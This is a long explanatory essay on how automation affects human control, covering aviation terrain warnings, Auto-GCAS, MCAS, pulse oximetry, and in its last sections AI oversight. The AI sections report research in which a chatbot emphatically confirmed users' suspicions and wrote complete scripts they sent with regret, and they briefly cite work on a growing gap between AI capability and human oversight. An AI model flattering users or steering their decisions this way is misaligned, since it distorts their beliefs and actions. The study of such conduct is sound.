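A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that shines light through the skin to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. During an operation it sounds an alarm if the level falls too low. It does not adjust the patient's breathing or oxygen supply. The anaesthetist has to find and correct the cause, such as a blocked airway or a disconnected tube. Before oximeters, anaesthetists relied on signs such as the colour of the patient's skin, which can change late.

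Unlike terrain warnings, the pulse oximeter has been tested in a randomized trial. In 1993, Moller and colleagues in Denmark published a trial in which they randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to care with or without an oximeter. *A proposal to make the pulse oximetry as omnipresent as thermometry* reports that staff detected low oxygen in 7.9 percent of the patients with an oximeter and 0.4 percent of those without one.

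But the patients' outcomes differed much less. *Pulse oximetry*, a review of the evidence, says that fewer patients in the oximeter group had myocardial ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. The two groups had similar numbers of postoperative complications and hospital deaths.

The same review describes a later trial of 1,219 patients on a ward after surgery. Staff monitored about half of them continuously with an oximeter and used one on the others only when a nurse or doctor thought it necessary. Of the continuously monitored patients, 6.7 percent went to intensive care, compared with 8.5 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly a quarter of the time. Fewer of the continuously monitored patients went there because of lung problems, which an oximeter would be most likely to help with.

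*Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries*, a cost-effectiveness study, cites a systematic review of the randomised trials. The review found that oximeters reduced the incidence of low oxygen by 33 to 67 percent. Anaesthetists therefore corrected the problem or kept it from developing, but the review found no statistically significant effect on deaths.

### Why better information need not change outcomes

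There is one possible explanation in the Danish figures. Because the researchers assigned patients at random, low oxygen should have been about as common in both groups before anyone responded to it. If so, about one patient in 13 without an oximeter had an undetected episode, and most of them came to no lasting harm. An alarm can't improve the outcome for a patient who would have recovered anyway. By contrast, a crew that never notices it is flying toward a mountain will almost certainly crash.

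Many complications after surgery also have causes an oximeter can't detect, such as infection or bleeding, so preventing every episode of low oxygen wouldn't prevent them. In some patients, the anaesthetist can see on the monitor that oxygen is falling but can't quickly treat the cause, much as the crew of American 965 heard the warning but couldn't climb fast enough to clear the ridge.

The trials may also have missed a real benefit. According to the cost-effectiveness study, deaths around surgery are so rare that none of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on them. Suppose that undetected low oxygen kills one surgical patient in 10,000. Without oximeters, each half of the Danish trial would then have about one such death on average. Even if oximeters prevented all of these deaths, the two groups would differ by only about one death, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

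How much control the oximeter adds therefore depends on the goal. It clearly helps an anaesthetist keep a patient's oxygen level up. It is not proven to save lives, though it plausibly does for the few patients whose oxygen would otherwise have stayed low for too long. Unlike TCAS, it adds control without reducing anyone else's authority.

*Pulse Oximetry—A Perioperative Perspective* states that oximeters reduce complications and deaths after surgery, which is more than the randomised trials found. *Non-invasive monitoring of oxygen delivery in acutely ill patients* points to a marked fall in the proportion of malpractice claims that involve breathing problems under anaesthesia. The fall suggests that oximeters helped, but anaesthesia improved in other ways over the same years, so this evidence has the same weakness as before-and-after comparisons of terrain warnings. A trial large enough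 to settle the question is unlikely, because the World Health Organization now lists the oximeter as essential for safe surgery and few doctors would agree to operate without one.

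## Systems that take the controls themselves

A spoken warning cannot help an unconscious pilot. Fighter pilots can black out in a hard turn because the forces drain blood from the brain, and in cloud they can lose track of which way is up. The US Air Force and its partners therefore developed the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS), which takes control for a few seconds and flies the aircraft away from the ground if the pilot does not react. Auto-GCAS should reduce pilots' control if they have control only when they move the controls themselves.

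### Why warnings did not save fighter pilots

Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accounts for 26 percent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The military definition of CFIT is wider than the civilian one. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, it includes crashes in which the pilot began a manoeuvre too low or too slow to complete it.

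Many fighters already had terrain warnings. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a 2005–06 Defense Department study which found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) had not changed despite numerous warning systems. The study made the business case for Auto-GCAS, so its authors had a reason to stress that warnings had failed. Still, the contrast with airlines is large, because their CFIT rate fell by a factor of five or more while they relied on warnings.

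One reason these systems take the controls is that the pilot may be unable to fly. A blackout in a hard turn lasts 12 seconds on average, and the pilot needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A fighter diving at 45 degrees and 500 knots loses about 600 feet every second, so it would drop about 7,200 feet before the pilot woke up and about 16,000 feet before the pilot could fly properly again.

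A disoriented pilot is awake but may do the wrong thing. A pilot who believes an upside-down aircraft is upright may pull back on the stick, which steers it toward the ground. In that situation, a "pull up" warning is dangerous unless the pilot rolls level first.

An earlier warning would not have solved the problem, because fighter pilots dive toward the ground on purpose, for example to fire at a target. In the dive above, an airliner's 30-second warning would begin at about 18,000 feet. Pilots who heard it on every attack run would soon switch it off, as the floatplane pilots at Ketchikan did with theirs.

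### The last second and a half

Work on Auto-GCAS began in 1984. The first version measured height with a radar altimeter, much like the early GPWS. Engineers added a stored terrain map between 1990 and 1992, and the system entered service on F-16s in 2014.

An inertial navigation system places the aircraft on the map, and the computer builds a profile of the terrain the aircraft could cross. It also calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a margin for errors in the map, the sensors and the calculation. When that path is about to touch the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity (5g). It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

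In 1997, the designers began flight tests with Sweden to learn how late an automatic recovery could begin. Pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that pilots would accept an automatic recovery only if it began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

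In the 45-degree dive, a 5g pull-up uses about 1,600 feet, ignoring the time needed to roll level and build up the force. The system could therefore act from about 2,500 feet above flat ground. If it only sounded an alarm at that height, and the pilot took two seconds to react, the most common delay in Honeywell's recordings, the pilot would start to pull at about 1,300 feet and hit the ground.

An alarm that waited until pilots would accept an automatic recovery would sound too late for them to act on it. Pilots might tolerate a spoken warning somewhat earlier than they would tolerate a machine taking the stick, but at a fighter's speed the difference is small. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response to fast failures, and a fighter's last 2,500 feet are that kind of failure.

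The pilot gets some warning. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, which shows flight data in the pilot's forward view, move together as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act. A pilot who sees them closing can pull up before the system does.

### Preventing the crash comes last

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three design principles of Auto-GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Avoiding the collision may come last because a recovery based on a false reading of the aircraft's attitude could fly a safe aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which introduces an effort to build open-source versions of such systems, explains that a system should inhibit itself if it can't verify those readings.

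This order means the system will sometimes do nothing when it might have saved the pilot. The makers of terrain warnings for airliners accepted unnecessary alerts instead. Nearly all of Honeywell's look-ahead alerts sounded without real danger, which was tolerable because a pilot could judge the alert before moving the controls. If the computer had made the plane climb each time, it would have broken off many normal landings at runways missing from its database.

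That is one obstacle to fitting a similar system to airliners. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that engineers see no reason the technology could not work in civilian aircraft. But NLR wants to know where the system might interfere with standard airline operations, and notes that pilots insist on final authority. Airliners also can't climb as steeply as fighters. The FAA VAIL Project therefore gives slower aircraft at least three possible recoveries: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

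Fighter pilots keep a good deal of authority, since they can override a recovery or switch the system off. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose main reason for trusting the system was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked that it flew the same recovery they had learned to fly themselves.

Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers how much automation they would be comfortable with, on a scale from one to ten. Eighty percent chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. In an earlier survey, 65 percent of pilots chose the same level. Both groups were small, and their members had worked on the system, so they may have been more favourable than pilots in ordinary squadrons.

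The F-16 programme also developed a function that lets the pilot request a recovery. Lemoine, who has flown the F-16 and the F/A-18, describes how a pilot who realizes he is disoriented can use it to recover the aircraft. The pilot makes the decision, and the computer flies the recovery because he has temporarily lost the ability to do so. This reverses the arrangement in an airliner, where the computer gives the instruction and the pilot carries it out.

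Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects the system to save them every time might fly more aggressively, and could use the arrowheads to judge how close to the ground they can go. They give no evidence that pilots have done this.

### The pilots it has saved

In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division announced that Israel would install Auto-GCAS on its F-16s. She said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

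The full total is higher, at least 15 aircraft. The Aviationist reports that by 2022 the US Air Force had credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-16 figure has not changed since then, so either no F-16 pilot has needed saving in four years or the company is repeating an old count.

One of the F-16 pilots was a student with the Arizona Air National Guard who blacked out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. In June 2020, an F-22 pilot in Alaska reportedly became disoriented while flying on instruments. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*, the aircraft would probably have crashed without the system.

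These cases are better evidence of prevented accidents than most, because the system acts only when almost no time is left. A few of the pilots might have pulled up in the final second and a half, but the unconscious student almost certainly would not have.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of these F-16 deaths. Unlike the 95 percent estimate for terrain maps on business aircraft, this figure doesn't depend on pilots responding in time. Testing gives it some support. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure, but that record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about one in 560, and it doesn't show how the system handles every kind of sensor fault.

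### The Navy's decision

Aviation Week reported that the US Navy decided in 2026 to install Auto-GCAS on its Super Hornet fighters and on the Growler, an electronic warfare version of the same aircraft. Both already had a TAWS that warned of terrain and showed the pilot how to avoid it.

The Navy had wanted more than a warning for some time. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) cites the Navy's statement in budget documents that Auto-GCAS might have averted several fatal F/A-18 accidents in the previous 20 years. The Navy was arguing for funding, but it was also admitting that it had gone without a useful safeguard. In its defence law for 2019, Congress had called for safety improvements to the aircraft. In October 2024, a Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier in Washington state, killing both people aboard.

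The Marine Corps has a related system for its older Hornets. According to *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025), from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command, the system first gives visual and spoken warnings. If the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot at a safe altitude. It can't add power, because the older Hornet has manual throttles. Two squadrons flew 64 test flights, 16 of them over desert and mountains to check that the system would not activate needlessly.

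This design gives an alert pilot a chance to act and still protects one who can't. It suits aircraft that already have a warning system, though the warning helps only if it comes early enough for the pilot to respond.

### MCAS

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) also moved the controls without a command from the pilot. The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by turning the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing intended it to act only when the wing met the air at an unusually steep angle, which can lead to a stall.

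The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The captain raised it with a switch on the control column, but about five seconds after he released the switch, MCAS pushed it down again. Each activation could turn the stabilizer up to 2.5 degrees.

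Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, which had also investigated the Mount Salak crash, found that the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

The pilots could stop it with two cockpit switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the night before, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, and landed safely. But Boeing had told neither crew that MCAS existed and had left it out of the manual. In a 2021 agreement with American prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked.

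Pilots instinctively pull back on the control column when the nose drops. On earlier 737s, this stopped the stabilizer from automatically pushing the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. The false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning and made the two pilots' airspeed and altitude displays disagree. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct an unwanted activation. The NTSB found that the company's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alerts a failed sensor would set off.

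Boeing told airlines about MCAS after the first crash, but on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard and bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. The crew had used the cutoff switches, but MCAS had already pushed the stabilizer well out of position. The engines were still at takeoff power, and the plane was flying too fast for the pilots to turn the stabilizer back by hand against the force of the air on the tail. They apparently restored the electrical power so that they could use the switches on the control column, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

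The ground proximity warning had correctly sounded "don't sink" earlier in the flight. The crew were conscious and already trying to climb, but another computer had left the aircraft unable to carry out their response.

When the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, MCAS was still automatic. Boeing had changed it to compare both sensors and shut itself off if they disagreed. It could act only once each time the angle became too steep, and its strength was limited so that a pilot could still counter it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

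### Airbus' limits on the pilot's commands

Since the A320 entered service in 1988, Airbus has built airliners whose computers limit what the pilot can command. In normal operation, the computers keep the wing below its stall angle and the load on the airframe within 2.5g.

The A320's computers make a terrain escape easier to fly because the pilot can hold the stick fully back while they keep the aircraft just short of a stall. In a conventional airliner, the pilot has to find that limit by hand in a few seconds, while probably frightened. The A320 also retracts its speed brakes automatically when the pilot selects full thrust. The crew of American 965 had forgotten to retract theirs.

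The pilot loses some commands but can climb away more reliably. Heitzig and Potham's measure would count that as a gain in power, because pilots near a mountain want to clear it, not stall. Critics reply that a pilot may occasionally need to exceed the limits. In 1985, the crew of a China Airlines 747 pulled about 5g to recover from a dive over the Pacific, which damaged the aircraft, but they landed it. An Airbus's protections would have blocked that pull, although they might also have prevented the dive.

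The protection still depends on sensors. In October 2008, false readings of the wing's angle caused the computers of a Qantas A330 to push the nose down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. Each command lasted a couple of seconds, and the crew recovered and landed. On Air France flight 447 in June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of another A330, and the computers switched off the stall protection because they no longer had reliable data. The pilot at the controls held the nose too high, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

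Withdrawing the protection follows the same logic as "do no harm", since a computer with bad data shouldn't be steering. But an Airbus pilot who has learned that the aircraft won't stall has to notice that this is no longer true, probably during some other emergency. When Auto-GCAS switches off, the pilot's task doesn't change, because the system runs in the background while the pilot flies as usual.

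### Landing without a pilot

Garmin Autoland takes over for much longer. The FAA certified it in May 2020 to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It then chooses an airport, reports its actions to controllers, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who recovers can disconnect it.

Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that by October 2026 Autoland had only one recorded activation in a real emergency, and that the flight ended safely. The activation happened in Colorado in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure and the system engaged automatically. According to the operator, the two pilots had put on oxygen masks and could fly the aircraft, but chose to leave Autoland on.

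One landing is almost no evidence of how reliable the system is. The pilots' actions are more interesting, because they had authority throughout and used it to let the system continue. The button would add far more control for a passenger alone with an unconscious pilot, who would otherwise have to land the aircraft with a controller's help. Most passengers would have little chance of doing that.

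### What makes the difference

Who moves the controls is a poor guide to whether a person's goals determine the outcome. The Lion Air pilots had their hands on the controls for the whole flight but could not make the aircraft do what they wanted, while the Arizona student had no control for several seconds and was flying again shortly afterwards.

The operator's state matters more. An unconscious pilot has no effective control for a machine to take. Auto-GCAS also takes control from pilots who are merely distracted, but only in the last second and a half, when they have almost no time to use it. MCAS took control from alert pilots early in a flight that was in no danger until it acted.

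Even a well-timed intervention is unsafe if it relies on a false reading. Auto-GCAS could also create an emergency if its data were badly wrong, so its designers would rather it did nothing when it can't verify that data. MCAS had no such check, and comparing the aircraft's two sensors would probably have prevented both crashes. This makes sensor integrity the most important difference between the two systems. But a system with several sensors can still produce a false command, as in the Qantas accident, so it also matters how long the system can act before the pilot regains control.

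An override is useful only if the pilot knows when to use it and still has time. The Lion Air crew did not know that they were fighting MCAS. The Ethiopian crew had been given more information and used the right switches, but then could not turn the trim wheel by hand. Pilots need to be told about a system to override it, but they also need an override that works. Fighter pilots know that Auto-GCAS is there, can see when it is about to act, and can stop it without first diagnosing a fault.

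So few accidents make it hard to separate these factors further, especially since Boeing's redesign changed several at once. But the factors do narrow Wiener and Curry's worry about handing decisions to a distant software designer. Every system that acts on its own gives its designers some control over the aircraft. The Auto-GCAS designers set their limit by watching when pilots chose to pull up, and gave pilots a way to override the system. Boeing's designers relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it went wrong, but the company didn't tell them MCAS was there.

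## What the successful designs share and whether it extends to AI

Auto-GCAS and MCAS both move the controls, so comparing them can't show how much it matters whether the system or the pilot does the flying. The table also includes the systems that only warn. It rates six designs on eight features that might explain why some gave operators more effective control than others. The ratings are rough judgments.

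| Feature | Early GPWS | TAWS | TCAS | Pulse oximeter | Auto-GCAS | MCAS as first built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal the operator certainly holds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent sensing | Yes, but only straight down | Yes, if the position is right | Yes | Yes | Yes, with checks | One unchecked sensor |
| Rare activation | Mostly | Yes, for airlines | Yes | No | Yes | Not once the sensor failed |
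| Stated reason and action | Action only | Both | Both | Reason only | Arrowheads before it acts | Neither |
| Human actuation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Override | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rules discourage it | Yes | Yes | Yes, but crews had trouble using it |
| Rehearsed response | Not reliably | Yes, for airlines | Yes, but crews often fly it badly | No single response | Not needed | No |
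| Recorded events that help the maker fix errors | Mainly accidents | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Flight tests | Only after the crashes |

Leaving the flying to the pilot does not distinguish the successful designs from the failures. Auto-GCAS flies the recovery itself and has saved at least 15 aircraft, while early GPWS left all the flying to the pilots and gave no warning at Unalakleet. Having an override doesn't distinguish them either, because all six designs have one.

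Sensing is a better candidate for what the successful designs share. When airlines replaced early GPWS with TAWS, pilots kept the same authority and the most urgent order was still "pull up", but the computer could now detect ground ahead. At Mount Illimani, that would have raised the time available from at most 11 seconds to about 60. Sensing was also the most important difference between Auto-GCAS and MCAS.

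Good sensing doesn't help if the operator doesn't know what to do next or doesn't do it. Nearly every feature in the table was in place at Mount Salak, but the captain switched the system off.

The first row can't explain any difference in results, because all six designs serve a goal their operators share. Even MCAS served one, since no airline pilot wants to stall. The designs therefore don't show what happens when the goal is in doubt.

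### Learning from recorded alerts

The last row of the table may matter more than it seems, because it describes how a maker finds out that a design is wrong. By 2008 Honeywell had examined alert recordings from more than 11 million of the roughly 300 million flights by large Western-built jets. According to Bateman, these recordings led to better software and confirmed the runway locations in the database.

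In July 2002 a Federal Express Boeing 727 hit trees just short of the runway at Tallahassee, Florida, during a night visual approach. Its GPWS gave no terrain alert and was not designed to give one in that situation. With old software, Honeywell's terrain map system would also have given no alert. Bateman calculated that with current software and a direct GPS connection, it would have sounded "too low, terrain" 20 seconds before impact, enough time for the crew to climb away.

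A correction helps only the crews whose airlines install it. In 2006 an aircraft with Honeywell's system struck power lines about 1,200 metres short of a runway. The system, which had outdated software and no direct GPS connection, gave no warning. Bateman thought an up-to-date unit would have given the crew more than 30 seconds' warning.

Six cases are too few to show which features matter most. Eight features that are each either present or absent can combine in 256 ways, and careful designers tend to adopt several good ones together. The cases are also well known, and a warning device that people ignored would be easy to miss if no disaster led to an investigation.

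### The pilot keeps the job

The operators Bainbridge describes monitor a machine and take over when it fails. Terrain warning systems reverse these roles, so the pilot flies while the computer monitors, a task people do badly over long periods. If the computer fails, the pilot loses a safeguard but doesn't have to take over, because the pilot is already flying.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment that suggests why this helps. Thirty people did a complex control task in a simulator, with the computer handling different parts of it. While the automation worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen action. When it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This is a reason to leave the action with the operator, as terrain warnings do.

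The successful designs also keep the person responsible for the result actively in control. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the result. A pilot with a terrain warning system is still responsible for the flight and still flies the aircraft.

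Bainbridge's argument still partly applies, however. Modern crews spend much of a flight watching an autopilot, so a terrain warning often protects them from the problem she described without removing it. Most pilots also never use the escape climb outside a simulator, so their skill at it can decay.

Pilots can also use the computer for more than its designers intended. Learmount reported in FlightGlobal a concern that pilots might use the terrain display, instead of the proper approach aids, to navigate along valleys to an airport. The computer would then no longer be an independent check, because a wrong position could both lead the crew toward a mountain and keep the alarm from sounding.

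### Grading automation stage by stage

For decades engineers described automation with a single scale. The best-known version, which Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. The computer gives no help at level one, suggests one course of action at level four, acts and then tells the person at level seven, and decides everything and ignores the person at level ten. The engineers who favoured level seven for Auto-GCAS seem to have been using this scale.

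In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) graded automation separately for four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

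Under this scheme, a TAWS is highly automated in sensing and analysis. It is at about level four in choosing the action, because it suggests only one, and at level one in carrying it out. Early GPWS had the same levels for both. The step from GPWS to TAWS therefore greatly increased the automation of sensing and analysis without further automating the choice of action or its execution. A single scale from human to machine would either miss this increase or show it as a loss of control for the pilot.

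Some researchers doubt that the grades are much use in design. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question the model's predictive value and whether the existing experiments can guide decisions about complex work. Wickens (2017) defends the model in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that simplifying some parts and elaborating others can meet some of the criticism.

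Auto-GCAS and MCAS support those who doubt the scale. Both systems sense, analyse, decide and act without asking the pilot, so they get similar grades at every stage. The scale measures how much of the task the computer does. It reflects the fact that Auto-GCAS keeps the pilot informed and MCAS did not, but it leaves out the number of sensors, the quality of the data and how long the system can act before the pilot regains control. A designer also needs to know these things to judge how badly the system can go wrong.

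### Control and automation as separate axes

Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and treats human control as a separate dimension from automation. He thinks the ten levels led designers to assume that more automation always means less user control, and that adding stages left this assumption in place, with full automation as the goal. The last point seems unfair to Parasuraman and colleagues, who asked how far to automate each function and so allowed for partial automation. But he is right that within any one stage, more automation on their scale still means less human control.

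He illustrates the two axes with pumps that give patients pain medication. A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control. A pump that sets the dose from body sensors adds automation but no control, and the sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger that lets the patient release a dose adds control, and a lockout of six to ten minutes prevents an overdose. His preferred design combines the trigger with sensors and software that adjust the dose, and it explains to patients why it limits their doses.

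Shneiderman doesn't want high levels of both automation and human control in every system. Airbags and pacemakers have to act too fast for a person to intervene, while people who play the piano want to do it themselves. He also warns against excess in either direction, and his example of too much automation is MCAS. Too much human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a simple lock could prevent, such as engaging a jet's reverse thrust in the air. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), a later review, also treats too much automation and too much human control as separate risks.

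The main objection is that there is no agreed way to measure control or automation, the framework's two axes. Shneiderman himself calls for objective measures. He offers spell checking as an example of automation that preserves the user's control, but *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that adopts his framework, rates a word processor with a spell-checker low on both.

Shneiderman is also inconsistent about anti-lock brakes. He first lists them among machines with high automation and low human control, then among products that combine high levels of both. Each description is right in one sense, because the driver gives up authority over each pulse of the brakes but gains effective control of the car by keeping its grip on a slippery road. A chart with a single axis for "control" can't show both changes.

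Terrain warnings are hard to place for another reason. A TAWS has almost no automation if the term means moving the controls, but a great deal if it includes sensing and analysis. Only under the broader definition is it evidence that high automation and high control can go together, and it is then one of the best examples. The broader definition fits better, because the computer does work that a navigator with a chart would otherwise have to do continuously. Choosing between the definitions depends on the four stages, so the two frameworks work better together than either does alone.

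Shneiderman's framework sets a goal but also leaves two of Bainbridge's main problems unsolved: how to stop skills from fading and how to keep people vigilant when they seldom have to act.

### The case for extending the lesson to AI

Several recent papers on AI describe control in terms that also apply to a cockpit. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), on the companies developing the most advanced AI, defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt an action while that can still change the outcome. The people responsible need information, authority, independence and time. The captain of flight 514 had the authority, but he got the right information too late to act on it.

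*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies similar reasoning to robots, arguing that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks information, training, physical access or time. A robot that hands over control to a person should communicate the hazard, its own limitations, the available actions and the time left. "Terrain, terrain, pull up" gives the hazard and an action in four words, and the earlier caution gives the crew a rough idea of how long they have.

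The robotics paper leaves fast physical hazards, such as collisions and loss of balance, to automatic protection, and leaves people the ambiguous, high-stakes decisions that allow enough time to think. Auto-GCAS and TAWS divide flying in much the same way. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same limit on human reaction time in finance, where trading software could destabilize a market before the traders react, which would make their authority meaningless.

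Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the worry about more capable machines as a gap:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people and institutions can do to monitor, constrain and interrupt them

They caution that neither quantity has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove that control is inadequate. Terrain warnings are relevant because they show how a more capable machine can add to people's ability to monitor and interrupt. An AI system that reliably spotted errors in other systems' work could do the same if it alerted someone able to act.

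A more capable assistant can also do less harm to bystanders. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, helping one person reduced a bystander's influence in 27 to 96 percent of environments, depending on the conditions. The assistant's objective made a large difference even when the layout stayed the same, and greater capability did not always increase the harm. The environments were small grid worlds with simulated people, so the results show only that greater capability doesn't necessarily reduce people's control.

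The case for extending these designs to AI has a practical weakness. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the people able to build an AI system, the people able to check it, and the people with the authority to stop it are different, and no structure connects them. An airline captain who hears the alarm has the controls within reach, whereas an AI company could build an excellent alarm and still have nobody in a position to act on it.

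### When people follow the machine's script

Someone who asks a chatbot what to say to a partner, then sends the answer, is using a system that advises but leaves the action to a human. The user can edit the message, ignore it or wait a day. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found users in this position who still seem to have lost control.

In the study, people are disempowered to the extent that they believe false things about their situation, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. In one example, a person who wants to protect a forest asks an assistant to draft a public comment. If the comment misstates the person's position, submitting it doesn't fit their values, even though nothing prevented them from writing a better one.

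A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing over a value-laden decision, whether or not it turned out badly. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as expressions of regret.

Their sample was 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025. The analysis had four steps:

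1. A small AI model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones.
2. A larger model graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion, and checked the moderate and severe ones for signs of actual harm.
3. The larger model summarized what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar summaries, so that the researchers could describe common patterns without exposing individual conversations.

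The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Signs of distorted action were slightly more common than severe potential because the researchers also found them in moderate cases. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

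In conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' actions, the AI most often gave the user a complete script. Many of these conversations were about personal relationships. In one group, users asked what to say to a romantic interest, and the AI told them the exact wording, which emojis to use and how many hours to wait before sending. They accepted the text with few or no changes and came back for the next instruction, sometimes over more than 50 exchanges.

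Sharma and colleagues write that users "appear" to have used these scripts verbatim, because a transcript usually shows a user promising to send a message and not the message itself. The clearest evidence is about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the assistant had written or coached them to write. Many said explicitly that they had sent them, and many regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

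The pattern is better supported than the exact rates. The larger model's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that graded every conversation as mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The first step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and users who regret a message may never return to say so. The study covers one company's chatbot, and that company's own models did the grading.

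Even if the true rates were several times lower, the study would still count against the idea that advice doesn't threaten a person's control as long as that person takes the final step. These users had the authority and means to refuse, and usually plenty of time, but many of them seem to have lacked an independent judgment of the advice. Some asked the assistant whether they should send the message it had written.

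But following a script doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone else isn't disempowering in itself, and a person who struggles to write a difficult message may be glad to have one that says what they mean. The study could not measure how many of the silent users were in that position.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Airline pilots also follow a machine's instructions exactly, and doing so usually adds to their control. They can do this safely because every crew decided before takeoff that it wants to avoid hitting terrain. The warning helps them reach that goal without affecting their choice of it. But choosing the words of a message ending a relationship is part of deciding what one wants, so a user who delegates the words to an AI may delegate that decision too. Chin and colleagues argue that people must be able to keep revising their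 goals if they are to stay in control.

Terrain warnings also follow fixed rules that an outsider can test, as the NTSB did for the crash in the Azores. No fixed rule determines when a chatbot will call someone's husband a narcissist. Sharma and colleagues needed a second AI model to judge the first one's behavior, and their checks found that the second model sometimes misclassified conversations.

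Unlike a cockpit alarm, which has only a few fixed phrases, a chatbot can, over a long conversation, change what its user wants and how the user sees other people. In most of the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, the problem grew as the exchange went on. Users asked for confirmation of a suspicion, the assistant agreed emphatically, and the users built further claims on its agreement.

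Feedback can also make a chatbot worse. Honeywell's engineers could compare each alert with the terrain to see whether it had been right, but AI companies often train assistants partly on what people say they prefer. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted, or made value judgments, against their own values, often with regret, but users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings.

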